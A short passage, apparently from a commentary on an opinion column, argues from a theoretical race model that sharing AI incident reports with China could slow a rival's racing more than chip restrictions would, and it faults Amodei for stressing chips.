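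In the model, the follower stops racing ahead when it comes to believe that a disaster would do more harm, rather than when it gets fewer chips. The column therefore criticises Amodei for saying much more about chips than about sharing information on AI incidents with Beijing. A theoretical model can't show how the Chinese government would respond. But incident reports are among the safer things to share with a rival, and they could give developers outside the agreement their own reasons for restraint.
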